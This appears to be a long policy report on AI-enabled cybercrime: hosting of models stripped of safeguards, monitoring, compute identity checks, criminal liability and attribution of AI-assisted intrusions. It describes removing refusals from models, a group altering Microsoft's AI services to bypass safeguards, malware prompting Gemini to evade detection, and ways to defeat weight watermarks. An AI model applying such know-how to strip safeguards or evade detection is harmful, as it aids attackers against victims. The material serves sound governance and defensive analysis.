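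Hugging Face's rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another version stripped of its safeguards by the same creator, Audnai, stayed up. Audnai claims this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and users must accept conditions before downloading it. A third version, by a different group, also stayed up, although its description says it was "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators say they tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed only the first.

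The dispute is about the word "designed". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone copies with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

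Defenders have a use for models that don't refuse. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation of an AI-run intrusion into its systems in July. Staff first tried leading commercial models, which didn't work for a job that involved submitting large volumes of real attack data. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which benefits when people use open models, but the problem he describes is real. A start-up called Abliteration AI also earns money from models whose refusals have been removed. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) reports that these models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse.

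Hugging Face already lets creators require users to log in and give a reason before downloading a model, but the creator decides whom to admit, so this does little if the creator is advertising ransomware. It would be better for the host to require a login for copies whose safeguards have been removed, if the model tests above a set level of hacking ability, and to keep the records. Weaker models would be left alone, and security teams could still do their work. An approved user could still copy the files elsewhere, so the login would mainly deter casual misusers and give investigators a list of accounts to start from. A rule based on the model's name would do neither, because a creator can change the name.

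Hugging Face scans the files it hosts for malicious code that could damage the downloader's device, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans don't test whether a model would help someone harm other people.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable for illegal content if it knows about it and doesn't act promptly, but it doesn't have to search everything it stores. A model stripped of its safeguards is generally not illegal in itself, so a complaint about one may give the host no legal reason to remove it. For now, removal depends mostly on company policy.

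A host has more control when it also runs the models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that such hosts can monitor use much as an application developer can. The LAMEHUG malware relied on a model running on Hugging Face, which could therefore have cut it off.

### Rules written into licences

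Some developers publish an acceptable use policy that forbids harmful uses of their model. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only 106 (21.2%) had one, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). About 61% of the 500 used a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use and change the model.

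A use policy is hard to enforce when it is added to a licence that already grants the rights the policy tries to take back. US courts are also sceptical of terms that users never clearly accepted. Chae and colleagues add that model weights may not qualify for copyright at all, in which case a copyright licence has little legal basis. Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, have a usage policy that their pages on Hugging Face don't mention.

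A developer's usage policy has practical value with companies that have a reputation and assets to protect. For example, a cloud provider that wants to drop a customer for running a model with its safeguards removed can more easily justify doing so if the model's licence forbids what the customer is doing. Even a well-drafted policy won't deter an anonymous thief, whom the developer can't identify or sue.

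### What AI companies see, and what they lose

A company that runs its own model can see what an attacker asks the model to do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see the requests behind the whole campaign, so it was able to close the accounts and warn the victims.

Google described a smaller case the same month. An experimental malware program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to it. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024, and that some of them used several companies' models. OpenAI could see only part of the work in those cases.

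Reports like these don't show how much misuse the companies miss, and the closed models used by the hacker in Addis Ababa flagged very few of his requests.

When a user moves to an open model on another company's servers, that company holds any records of what they do there. An attacker who uses both companies' tools may still leave records with the first. The security company CrowdStrike believes the person behind this autumn's attacks on South Korean banks used Claude Code as well as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). If so, Anthropic may hold records of part of the campaign, even though ARTEX ran elsewhere.

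A provider that bans someone could warn other providers and the police, but US law makes warning the police harder. Companies generally can't give the government a customer's messages or records without a legal order, except in special cases such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, from Josh Gottheimer's office, describes a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The bill would help with foreign state hackers but not with domestic fraudsters.

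### Resellers, stolen keys and open servers

An API key is a kind of password that lets software use a model and identifies the account to bill. An illegal reseller steals keys, or opens accounts under false names, and sells access through its own website. Hundreds of customers may then appear to the provider as one, and only the reseller knows which of them sent a given request.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from its customers to get into its AI services. The group altered the services to get around their safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. These buyers could use a closed model without giving Microsoft their names, so they didn't need an open one.

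Providers can look for an API key whose use suddenly jumps or comes from several countries at once, and they can let customers cap their spending and restrict a key to certain IP addresses. These precautions probably do more good than cancelling stolen keys one at a time, because cancelling a key cuts off a reseller's customers only until the reseller finds another.

Some sellers offer much less than they advertise. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The service ran an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. It summarised public articles about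 security. The advertised automatic network scanning and shape-shifting viruses didn't exist.

Access to services of this kind sells for $60 to $700. If those prices applied here and each customer paid once, the business took in $12,000 to $140,000 in total. Its 4,000 accounts are evidence of interest, but they are not a count of capable attackers. The leak also shows that a criminal service can keep customer records, which police may be able to use if they obtain them.

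Other people's computers are another source of free access. In January 2026 Censys and the security company SentinelOne reported finding about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting open models, and were reachable from the public internet. A stranger who finds one without a password can use the model at the owner's expense, and any attack would then seem to involve the owner. Because the scans covered almost ten months, far fewer machines were exposed at any one moment, and many could run only small models. The company that provides a machine's internet connection can't see what the model is asked, but it can tell the owner that the machine is exposed, which is cheap and doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

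### Identity checks on people who rent chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, similar to those that require banks to check who their customers are. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreigners who opened or kept an account (Justia, 2024). They would have had to collect at least the customer's name, address, payment details and the IP addresses used for access, as well as the identity of anyone who ultimately owned the customer, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. Providers and their resellers would also have had to report foreign customers whose transactions could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits and criminal penalties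 among the consequences.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Draft legislation before the U.S. Congress (2026) in January would have ordered the department to require these know-your-customer checks, which suggests that they still weren't in force.

The government has moved faster on exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under a 2009 interpretation, renting out computing power over the internet did not count as exporting it. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department regulate such access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security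 Act* (2026). A new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions.

The rule requires an export licence for advanced chips if the seller knows a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold equals the performance of roughly 760 H100s.

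Someone can misuse an open model with far fewer chips than the rule's threshold. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would just fit on 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is less than 5% of the threshold. The rule will therefore hardly ever reveal a criminal who is running an existing model, though it may slow a Chinese company that is training a rival one.

Proposals for identity checks have the same weakness, because most of them were designed for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training involves a few large customers on long contracts, while using a model involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. This would protect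 privacy well, since nobody would have to look at the customer's data or code. But a customer can split the work among several providers, and someone misusing a model may never come near the limit.

A cloud company could also look for suspicious patterns in how customers use its chips. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that this could work for tasks that are prone to misuse and need unusually large amounts of computing, such as searching software for flaws. However, it says such work probably wouldn't stand out. A simulated attack using GLM-5.2 cost $46, and a programmer could easily spend that much on ordinary work. Security companies also search software for flaws, so even correctly identifying the task wouldn't show whether it was a crime.

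The same paper describes a more promising method for providers that run the model themselves. Software checks requests and keeps the logs for inspection only when it finds a strong sign of a particular kind of misuse, so staff never see most customers' requests. The method must raise very few false alarms, for the same reason that intrusion alerts must.

### Payment firms and banks

Payment firms know little about AI models, but they have power over the websites that host them, because a site that can't take cards may not survive. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, which had been used to make sexual images without consent. It acted under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

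Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban clearly displaced the models, though the number of files doesn't show how many people kept using them. Advance notice is fair to people whose work is lawful, but it also gave users time to save the plainly abusive material that the ban was meant to remove. Civitai would have done better to block downloads of that material on the day of the announcement.

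The pressure also affected only companies that needed card payments. Someone who hosts models for free, or sells access for cryptocurrency, is less vulnerable to it. Payment firms also tend to refuse whole categories of business to avoid trouble. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid its adult games from search after pressure from payment firms, although many of the games were legal. The developers could not appeal to a court. A payment firm that cuts off a site should at least name the content it objects to and give the site a chance to remove it.

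Banks have a more direct role in fraud that uses cloned voices. A bank can see that an elderly customer is sending an unusually large sum to a new account, even though it doesn't hear the call in which a supposed grandson asks for bail money. It can check whether the name on that account matches the one the customer typed, delay the payment and ring the customer back. These measures don't depend on recognising AI, so they work equally well whether the voice comes from an open model, a closed one or a human impersonator.

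Banks are more likely to look for fraud if they bear the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most individuals and very small businesses that are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank split the cost, so the fraudster's bank has a reason to look more closely at who opens accounts. British banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours.

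Large companies have to protect themselves. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers, worth a total of about $25 million, after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers by calling a number already on file would probably have prevented the fraud.

### When publishing a tool is a crime

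Whether a developer is guilty in a criminal court depends mainly on what the tool is for and what the developer knew or intended. The ARTEX developer's denial of responsibility, which The Straits Times reported, does not decide that question.

The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, covers tools designed or adapted primarily for committing offences, and exempts authorised testing. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program intending it to be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be, with a maximum sentence of two years. Germany has a similar offence, but its Constitutional Court held in 2009 that it doesn't cover a program merely because criminals could use it. China, where the ARTEX developer is reportedly from, punishes anyone who supplies a tool made specially for intrusion, or who supplies any tool to someone they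 know is breaking in. The United States relies largely on ordinary rules about helping others to commit crimes.

Taylor Huddleston's case shows that American prosecutors look for intent when someone sells a tool that can be misused. Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. Such programs have legitimate uses, but he admitted that he intended his to be used maliciously, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

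The known facts make a weaker case against ARTEX's developer, who gave it away for authorised testing and withdrew it soon after security companies linked it to the bank attacks. Much would depend on when the developer first learned of the abuse. People who kept distributing copies after October are in a worse position, at least under the British law, because by then newspapers had reported how criminals were using it. Those selling a commercial edition also profit from it.

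It would be unreasonable for courts to apply the British test of "likely" use to every open model, because somebody is almost certain to misuse any capable model with millions of downloads. The same is true of the testing tools that security teams use. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales therefore tells them to consider, among other things, whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes. A general model like GLM-5.3 would easily meet that criterion, but a copy stripped of its safeguards, whose creators boast that it writes working ransomware, might not. A few prosecutions of that kind would threaten honest developers much less than a broad new offence would, and would give hosts a clearer idea of what they have to remove.

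### Privacy and competition

The main objection to identity checks is that they create collections of personal data that thieves can steal. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) makes this argument after a breach in Flanders exposed the data of about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities. The attacker got in through a company that served recycling centres. The breach didn't involve identity checks for computing, so it is evidence of the danger of central databases in general. Breaches also give criminals more of other people's documents, which they can use to pass identity checks. In November 2024, the US Treasury warned banks that criminals were also using AI to forge such documents.

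Supporters of identity checks can reply that cloud companies already know the names and card numbers of most paying customers. A provider could also record that a check took place without keeping a copy of the passport. These are good answers for businesses, but they are less comforting to a journalist or dissident who has reason to fear any record at all.

The number of innocent people affected by an identity check depends on the threshold for checking a customer. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are misusers, and 40 of those misusers would give their real names. Checking everyone would mean collecting about 25,000 innocent customers' documents for each misuser identified. Now suppose only 5,000 customers rent enough chips to run the largest models, and 20 of them are misusers, 8 of whom would give their real names. Checking only this group would mean collecting about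 620 innocent customers' documents per misuser identified. It would miss people who misuse small models, but most of them could avoid a check by running the model at home.

The competition objection is that small companies, unlike big ones, can't afford compliance departments. Most members of i2Coalition, the hosting industry's association, are small or medium-sized, according to *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), its response to the Commerce Department's proposal. The proposal called for checks suited to a provider's size, but Gilbert + Tobin note that it also set a long list of minimum requirements for every provider.

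Private checks can be worse for competition than public ones. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now wants to know who smaller cloud companies' customers are before it allocates chips to those companies. Nvidia declined to comment. Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face. If both reports are right, one company may learn who rents its chips and decide which models the main host will carry. A public rule could at least limit what information a supplier may demand and how the supplier may use it.

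Exempting small cloud companies would ease the burden on them, but misusers could then move to those companies. *Beyond Training* warns that rules aimed only at the largest clouds would leave open models running elsewhere ungoverned. A better rule would apply to providers of any size, but only when a customer rents more than a set number of chips. Small companies without such customers would have no checks to do, and misusers couldn't avoid the checks by switching to a smaller provider.

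## Finding out who did it

A court has to convict a particular person, whereas a company can close an account without knowing who owns it. Investigators attributing an intrusion run with AI may want to know which tool or model the attacker used, who was operating it, and whether somebody else was directing that person. They can often answer one of these questions without making progress on the others.

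### How much proof each response needs

A court needs far better evidence to convict someone than a company needs to block an internet address, because a wrongful conviction may take away years of a person's life, while a mistaken block inconveniences people only until the company lifts it.

| Response | What investigators have to establish | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Which address or account the attack came from | Reasonable suspicion, under the company's own terms |
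| Public naming | Which person, group or government was responsible | No fixed standard, so accusers should state their confidence |
| Economic sanctions | A link between the target of the sanctions and the misconduct | In the US, reason to believe; in the EU, a sufficiently solid factual basis |
| Conviction | That the defendant did it, with the intent the law requires | Beyond reasonable doubt |

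Governments can base economic sanctions on secret intelligence, and the target can usually challenge them only afterwards. Officials can therefore sanction people whom prosecutors could not convict. An indictment also requires less proof than a conviction, because a US grand jury needs only probable cause to issue one.

Security companies that name attackers usually use terms from intelligence agencies, which rate the probability of a claim separately from the quality of the evidence. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. "Moderate confidence" means that the evidence is credible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. Companies may use these terms more loosely, but either one falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

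### The attacker of the South Korean banks

From late September to early October 2026, someone used the attack framework ARTEX to steal customer data from South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, describes how the company got from the banks to a possible suspect:

1. It linked all the attacks to one IP address.
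2. The server at that address was running ARTEX. It also had an open folder containing instructions in Chinese for Anthropic's Claude Code.
3. The instructions mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main server.
4. Open folders on that server held ARTEX's settings, along with memory files and session histories from Claude Code.
5. In one session, the user had asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details.

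The details included a Telegram account, an age of 26, study at South China University of Technology and a location in Maoming, Guangdong province.

The evidence about the tools is strong. The attacker reportedly entered one bank through a loan-enquiry service for brokers and another through a system for employees' phones. The methods alone might not have connected the two break-ins, but the shared address did. CrowdStrike also found that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove that the attacker used Anthropic's own model. However, Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that trade in Korean data.

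The evidence about the person is much weaker. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make him 19, and later gave his age as 26. People lie on résumés, and a criminal seeking a job under a false identity might have had the same conversation with an AI model.

CrowdStrike was more careful about this than some of the coverage. It called the attacker unknown in the title of its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), and concluded with "moderate confidence" only that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It inferred the language from the Chinese prompts and the use of ARTEX. That was reasonable in early October, but an English translation of ARTEX appeared on 8 October, so using the tool is now weaker evidence that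 someone speaks Chinese.

CrowdStrike said separately that the personal details "likely" belonged to the attacker. On 8 October, AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in Guangdong. A version published a day later, Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), used "was likely" instead. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reported that the company could not confirm the link.

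Several probable steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the Hong Kong server belonged to the bank attacker, a 90% chance that the attacker, rather than another user, asked for the résumé, and a 60% chance that the details in it are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 51%. That is enough to justify further enquiries but not a conviction.

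CrowdStrike's report also included a phone number, and AsiaOne reports that a man who answered it said he knew nothing about the matter. A guilty man would probably say the same, so his denial is weak evidence. But if he is innocent, a well-known company has publicly linked him to a major crime. CrowdStrike could have given the number to the police and left it out of the report.

On 8 October, South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had identified 28 IP addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide the real trail. The next day they enlarged their team from 28 people to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, as Jhoo (2026) reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*. By then, investigators had confirmed leaks at seven firms. Two weeks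 later, Moon (2026) reported in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that banks were promising to spend more on AI-powered security. Police do not appear to have made an arrest since.

The police could still strengthen the case. Telegram may have a record of the phone number or IP addresses the account used, and AI companies may have payment records. The best evidence would be a suspect's own computer containing the stolen data or the same session files as the server.

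### The hacker in Addis Ababa

There is better evidence for the identity of the man who broke into at least 14 companies from Addis Ababa. He had installed his AI agents on someone else's server. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's whole working folder before cleaning the machine, and passed the files to analysts.

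His résumé was one of several clues. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he also confirmed his home IP address to the AI agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* adds that he was active during business hours in Addis Ababa. The hours agree with the résumé and the home IP address, which are different kinds of evidence, but would mean little alone because Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi are in the same time zone. In the Korean case, the personal details all come from AI sessions and partly contradict one another.

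The files also show how AI records can mislead an investigator. A software developer had used Claude Code for months to design websites. In February 2026 the hacker broke into the developer's server, and two weeks later he copied the whole Claude Code installation to his own server. The session histories therefore mixed the developer's legitimate work with the hacker's crimes. OALABS Research separated the two by sorting more than 1,000 sessions by date, using a program it had Claude write.

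The hacker also kept other stolen copies of Claude in his folder, so a prosecutor relying on the résumé would have to show that it came from him and not from a previous owner. This is one reason the home address matters so much. The logs record the break-ins, but OALABS Research found no confirmation in them that he had made any money, so intrusion would be easier to prove than extortion.

### Who gave the orders

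Analysts usually infer who directed a hacking campaign from its targets, tools and infrastructure, because hackers seldom leave written orders on a server. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found an open folder from a campaign against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. The operators had written their notes in Simplified Chinese, rented servers in Hong Kong and used Claude Code with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. In *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), Hunt.io concluded that the evidence was consistent with hackers based in China, but declined to name a group. Another security company, Deepwatch, attributed what appears to be the same campaign "with high confidence" to suspected state-sponsored operators.

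Hunt.io's conclusion fits the published evidence better. Language and servers are clues to where the operators are based, but they don't identify an employer. The choice of government targets points towards espionage, but the same operators also attacked payment and billing companies.

Even a clear financial motive wouldn't rule out a government. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners publicly named Andariel, a North Korean state hacking group. CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* says the group paid for its spying with ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations. It sometimes carried out spying and ransomware operations on the same day or against the same victim. The person who attacked the South Korean banks could therefore want money and still work for a state, although nothing published so far suggests that he works for one.

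Shared resources are usually better evidence than motive that several groups are under common direction. In *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries*, CrowdStrike inferred central coordination among three North Korean groups from their shared tools and infrastructure. Attack frameworks like ARTEX weaken the evidence from shared tools, because two groups may use the same tool only because both downloaded it. Private servers that both groups control are still strong evidence of a link.

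### Does AI hide its users or expose them?

Investigators have long identified hackers partly by their habits, such as how they write code, which spelling mistakes they make and when they work. Some people expect AI to remove these clues, because a model writes code in its own style, produces emails without its operator's mistakes and can work while the operator sleeps. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had sent victims polished business documents that a model had probably written. Kimsuky had also experimented with running language models on its own machines, where no AI company keeps records.

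Others think AI makes attackers easier to identify. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a Cisco Talos study of AI files that hackers left exposed, points out that programs like Claude Code store users' prompts on the computer where they run. Hackers write those prompts and their notes in their own words. The researchers concluded with medium confidence that one hacker spoke French, because his working notes were in French even though his instruction file was in English. Another left a username in his folder names. A third wrote such colloquial Turkish that he was almost certainly a Turkish speaker, but the researchers were less confident that he lived in Turkey. They warn that language alone can't establish nationality or location.

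Each side is right about different evidence. The code, messages and traffic that reach a victim now reveal less about who the attacker is, so a bank that has only its own logs is worse off than before. The files on the attacker's computer have become more revealing, because they may contain the whole plan in the attacker's own words, but police normally need a suspect before they can seize a computer. This evidence is even harder to get when the attacker runs a private copy of an open model, because the software around it may still save every prompt, but only on a disk that the attacker controls and can erase.

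Attackers can also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang built traces into their malware that pointed to North Korea, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Language models make such deception easier because anyone can now use them to produce fluent working notes in Korean or Chinese. Investigators should give the language of a file less weight than they used to, and give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of payments or server rentals.

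Careful intruders sometimes get caught. Intrinsec's *Rewinding the Breach* (2026) reports that investigators could use intruders' working patterns and infrastructure to help identify them, even though the intruders had hidden their tracks.

### Why the known cases are misleading

Most published accounts of how criminals use AI exist because somebody made a mistake. Cisco Talos obtained its files when hackers accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). CrowdStrike and Hunt.io both found open folders, and OALABS Research was lucky that a server owner was alert.

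Known cases can greatly overstate the share of attackers who are careless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attackers are careless, and that researchers find the files of half the careless ones but only 1% of the others. They would find 50 careless attackers and 9 careful ones, so careless attackers would make up about 85% of known cases but only 10% of all attackers.

Nobody knows the real proportions. Careless people can also be skilled. The operators Hunt.io studied left 2,431 files in an open folder, yet they could write attack code for a specific version of a program and had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. The exposed cases don't show that capable groups never make mistakes, or that AI is mainly a tool for amateurs.

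A list of incidents reported by victims is a fairer sample, because it includes attacks whether or not the attacker made a mistake. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) lists 18 attacks that South Korean financial firms reported from 2024 to 8 October 2026 and that seemed to come from abroad. Authorities had identified the attackers in two (11%). In 13 others they had only foreign IP addresses, and in the remaining three they didn't know even an apparent country of origin.

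Both identified attackers were ransomware groups, GUNRA and INC Ransom. Such groups usually tell victims who they are, because they want to be paid and to maintain a reputation. Naming a group doesn't identify its members. The sample is small, leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, and may include many attacks that didn't involve AI. But someone designing a use-focused regime should plan for an identification rate closer to one in nine than to the near-certainty of the Addis Ababa case.

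### Identifying the model

Model forensics is the study of where a model or its output came from. Some of its methods need the weights, and others need only text.

A developer can put a watermark in the weights themselves, separate from any mark in the model's output. Uchida and colleagues showed how in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). During training, they nudged the weights until a secret calculation on them produced a chosen string of ones and zeros:

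*bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise*

Here *w* stands for the weights and *X* for the secret key. An unrelated model has about an even chance of matching each bit, so its chance of matching a whole 256-bit string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In tests on image-recognition models, the whole watermark survived after the researchers deleted 65% of the weights. Two years later, however, Wang and Kerschbaum found that the method left a statistical trace in the weights, which an opponent could use to detect the watermark and then overwrite it.

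Other tests can detect shared ancestry without a watermark. Training starts from random numbers, and a modified copy keeps traces of its parent's starting numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues measured how closely the internal parts of two models matched, then shuffled interchangeable parts of one model and measured again. Shuffling should make no difference on average if the models are unrelated, but the original order matches much better if one descends from the other. The method correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models.

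Investigators who can't get a model's weights can compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In trials covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models flagged as copies were copies, and the test found 80% to 90% of all the copies. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

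Software can also guess which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish text by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Pasquini and colleagues' fake servers identified the models behind agents almost as reliably.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a criminal investigation. In both experiments the correct model was always among the candidates, whereas an attacker may be using an altered model that nobody has sampled. A victim may also have only a few commands to examine rather than paragraphs of prose. Casper and colleagues recommend forensic methods mainly for tracking how open models spread and how people use them. The methods suit that purpose better because a researcher counting thousands of copies can tolerate some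 errors.

### From the model to its user

Because so many attackers use the same few models, even identifying the model with certainty usually leaves too many suspects. Narrowing a million possible users down to one requires halving the group about 20 times, and identifying a model that half of them use halves it only once. The developer of a closed model can then search its accounts, but with a downloaded model there may be no account to search. Even when there is an account, it may belong to another victim, as the Addis Ababa hacker's use of a stolen installation shows.

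A rare model is more useful for identifying the attacker. If an attacker used an altered copy that only five accounts had downloaded, the police could use the host's records to start with those five. If they then found an unusual model on a suspect's laptop, a forensic test could show that it came from the same source as a copy on the attack server. The suspect could reply that other people had downloaded it too, so prosecutors would still need evidence connecting the suspect to the attack, such as the stolen data, the session logs or the money.

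## What arrests, takedowns and economic sanctions achieve against cybercrime

Few reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest, but nobody knows exactly how few. The best-known estimate, from the Washington think tank Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), is less than one arrest for every 100 malicious incidents reported to the US government each year. A co-author explained in Lawfare that they had divided the computer crime arrests reported by the Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service by the number of incidents. This ratio does not measure an offender's chance of getting caught. If police arrest one man who attacked 200 companies, they have solved 200 crimes, but the ratio is only 0.5%. Third Way also warned, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *How to Punish Cybercriminals* (2018), that the 300,000 reports a year were probably a vast undercount of incidents.

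Germany's figures are newer and more useful. German police count a case as cleared when they know the legal identity of at least one suspect. The table gives the 2025 results from *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of the federal criminal police (BKA). The last percentage combines the other two.

| Where the offender acted | Cases | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| In Germany | 126,034 | 31.4% |
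| Abroad, or nobody knows where | 207,888 | 2.0% |
| Total | 333,922 | About 13% |

The gap between domestic and foreign cases comes partly from how the police sort them. They count a case as foreign even when nothing shows where the offender is, so the hardest cases end up in that group. But the BKA also reports that promising leads can fail because authorities abroad won't cooperate. According to the Bavarian Interior Ministry (2026), Bavaria cleared 4.8% of all crimes committed from abroad, not only hacking, in 2025, down from 5.8% the year before.

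A cleared case may never reach a court. England and Wales publish the share of crimes that lead to a charge or summons, but the latest figures leave out fraud and hacking while the police move to a new reporting system. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that police charged or summonsed a suspect in 7.3% of other crimes with a victim, such as assault and theft, and closed 69.4% of thefts without identifying a suspect. These crimes, like cybercrime, therefore usually go unpunished. The United States can't make such a comparison properly because it lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime, according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress.

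Unreported crimes lower the true rate further. If police identify a suspect in 13% of the cases they hear about, but hear about only one case in six, they identify a suspect in about 2% of all cases, unless they come across the others while investigating. One in six is realistic, since that share of victims had come forward in a large hacking case in Seoul in October 2026. TechTarget notes that even victims who report often lack the technical records a prosecution needs.

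### Websites that sell attacks

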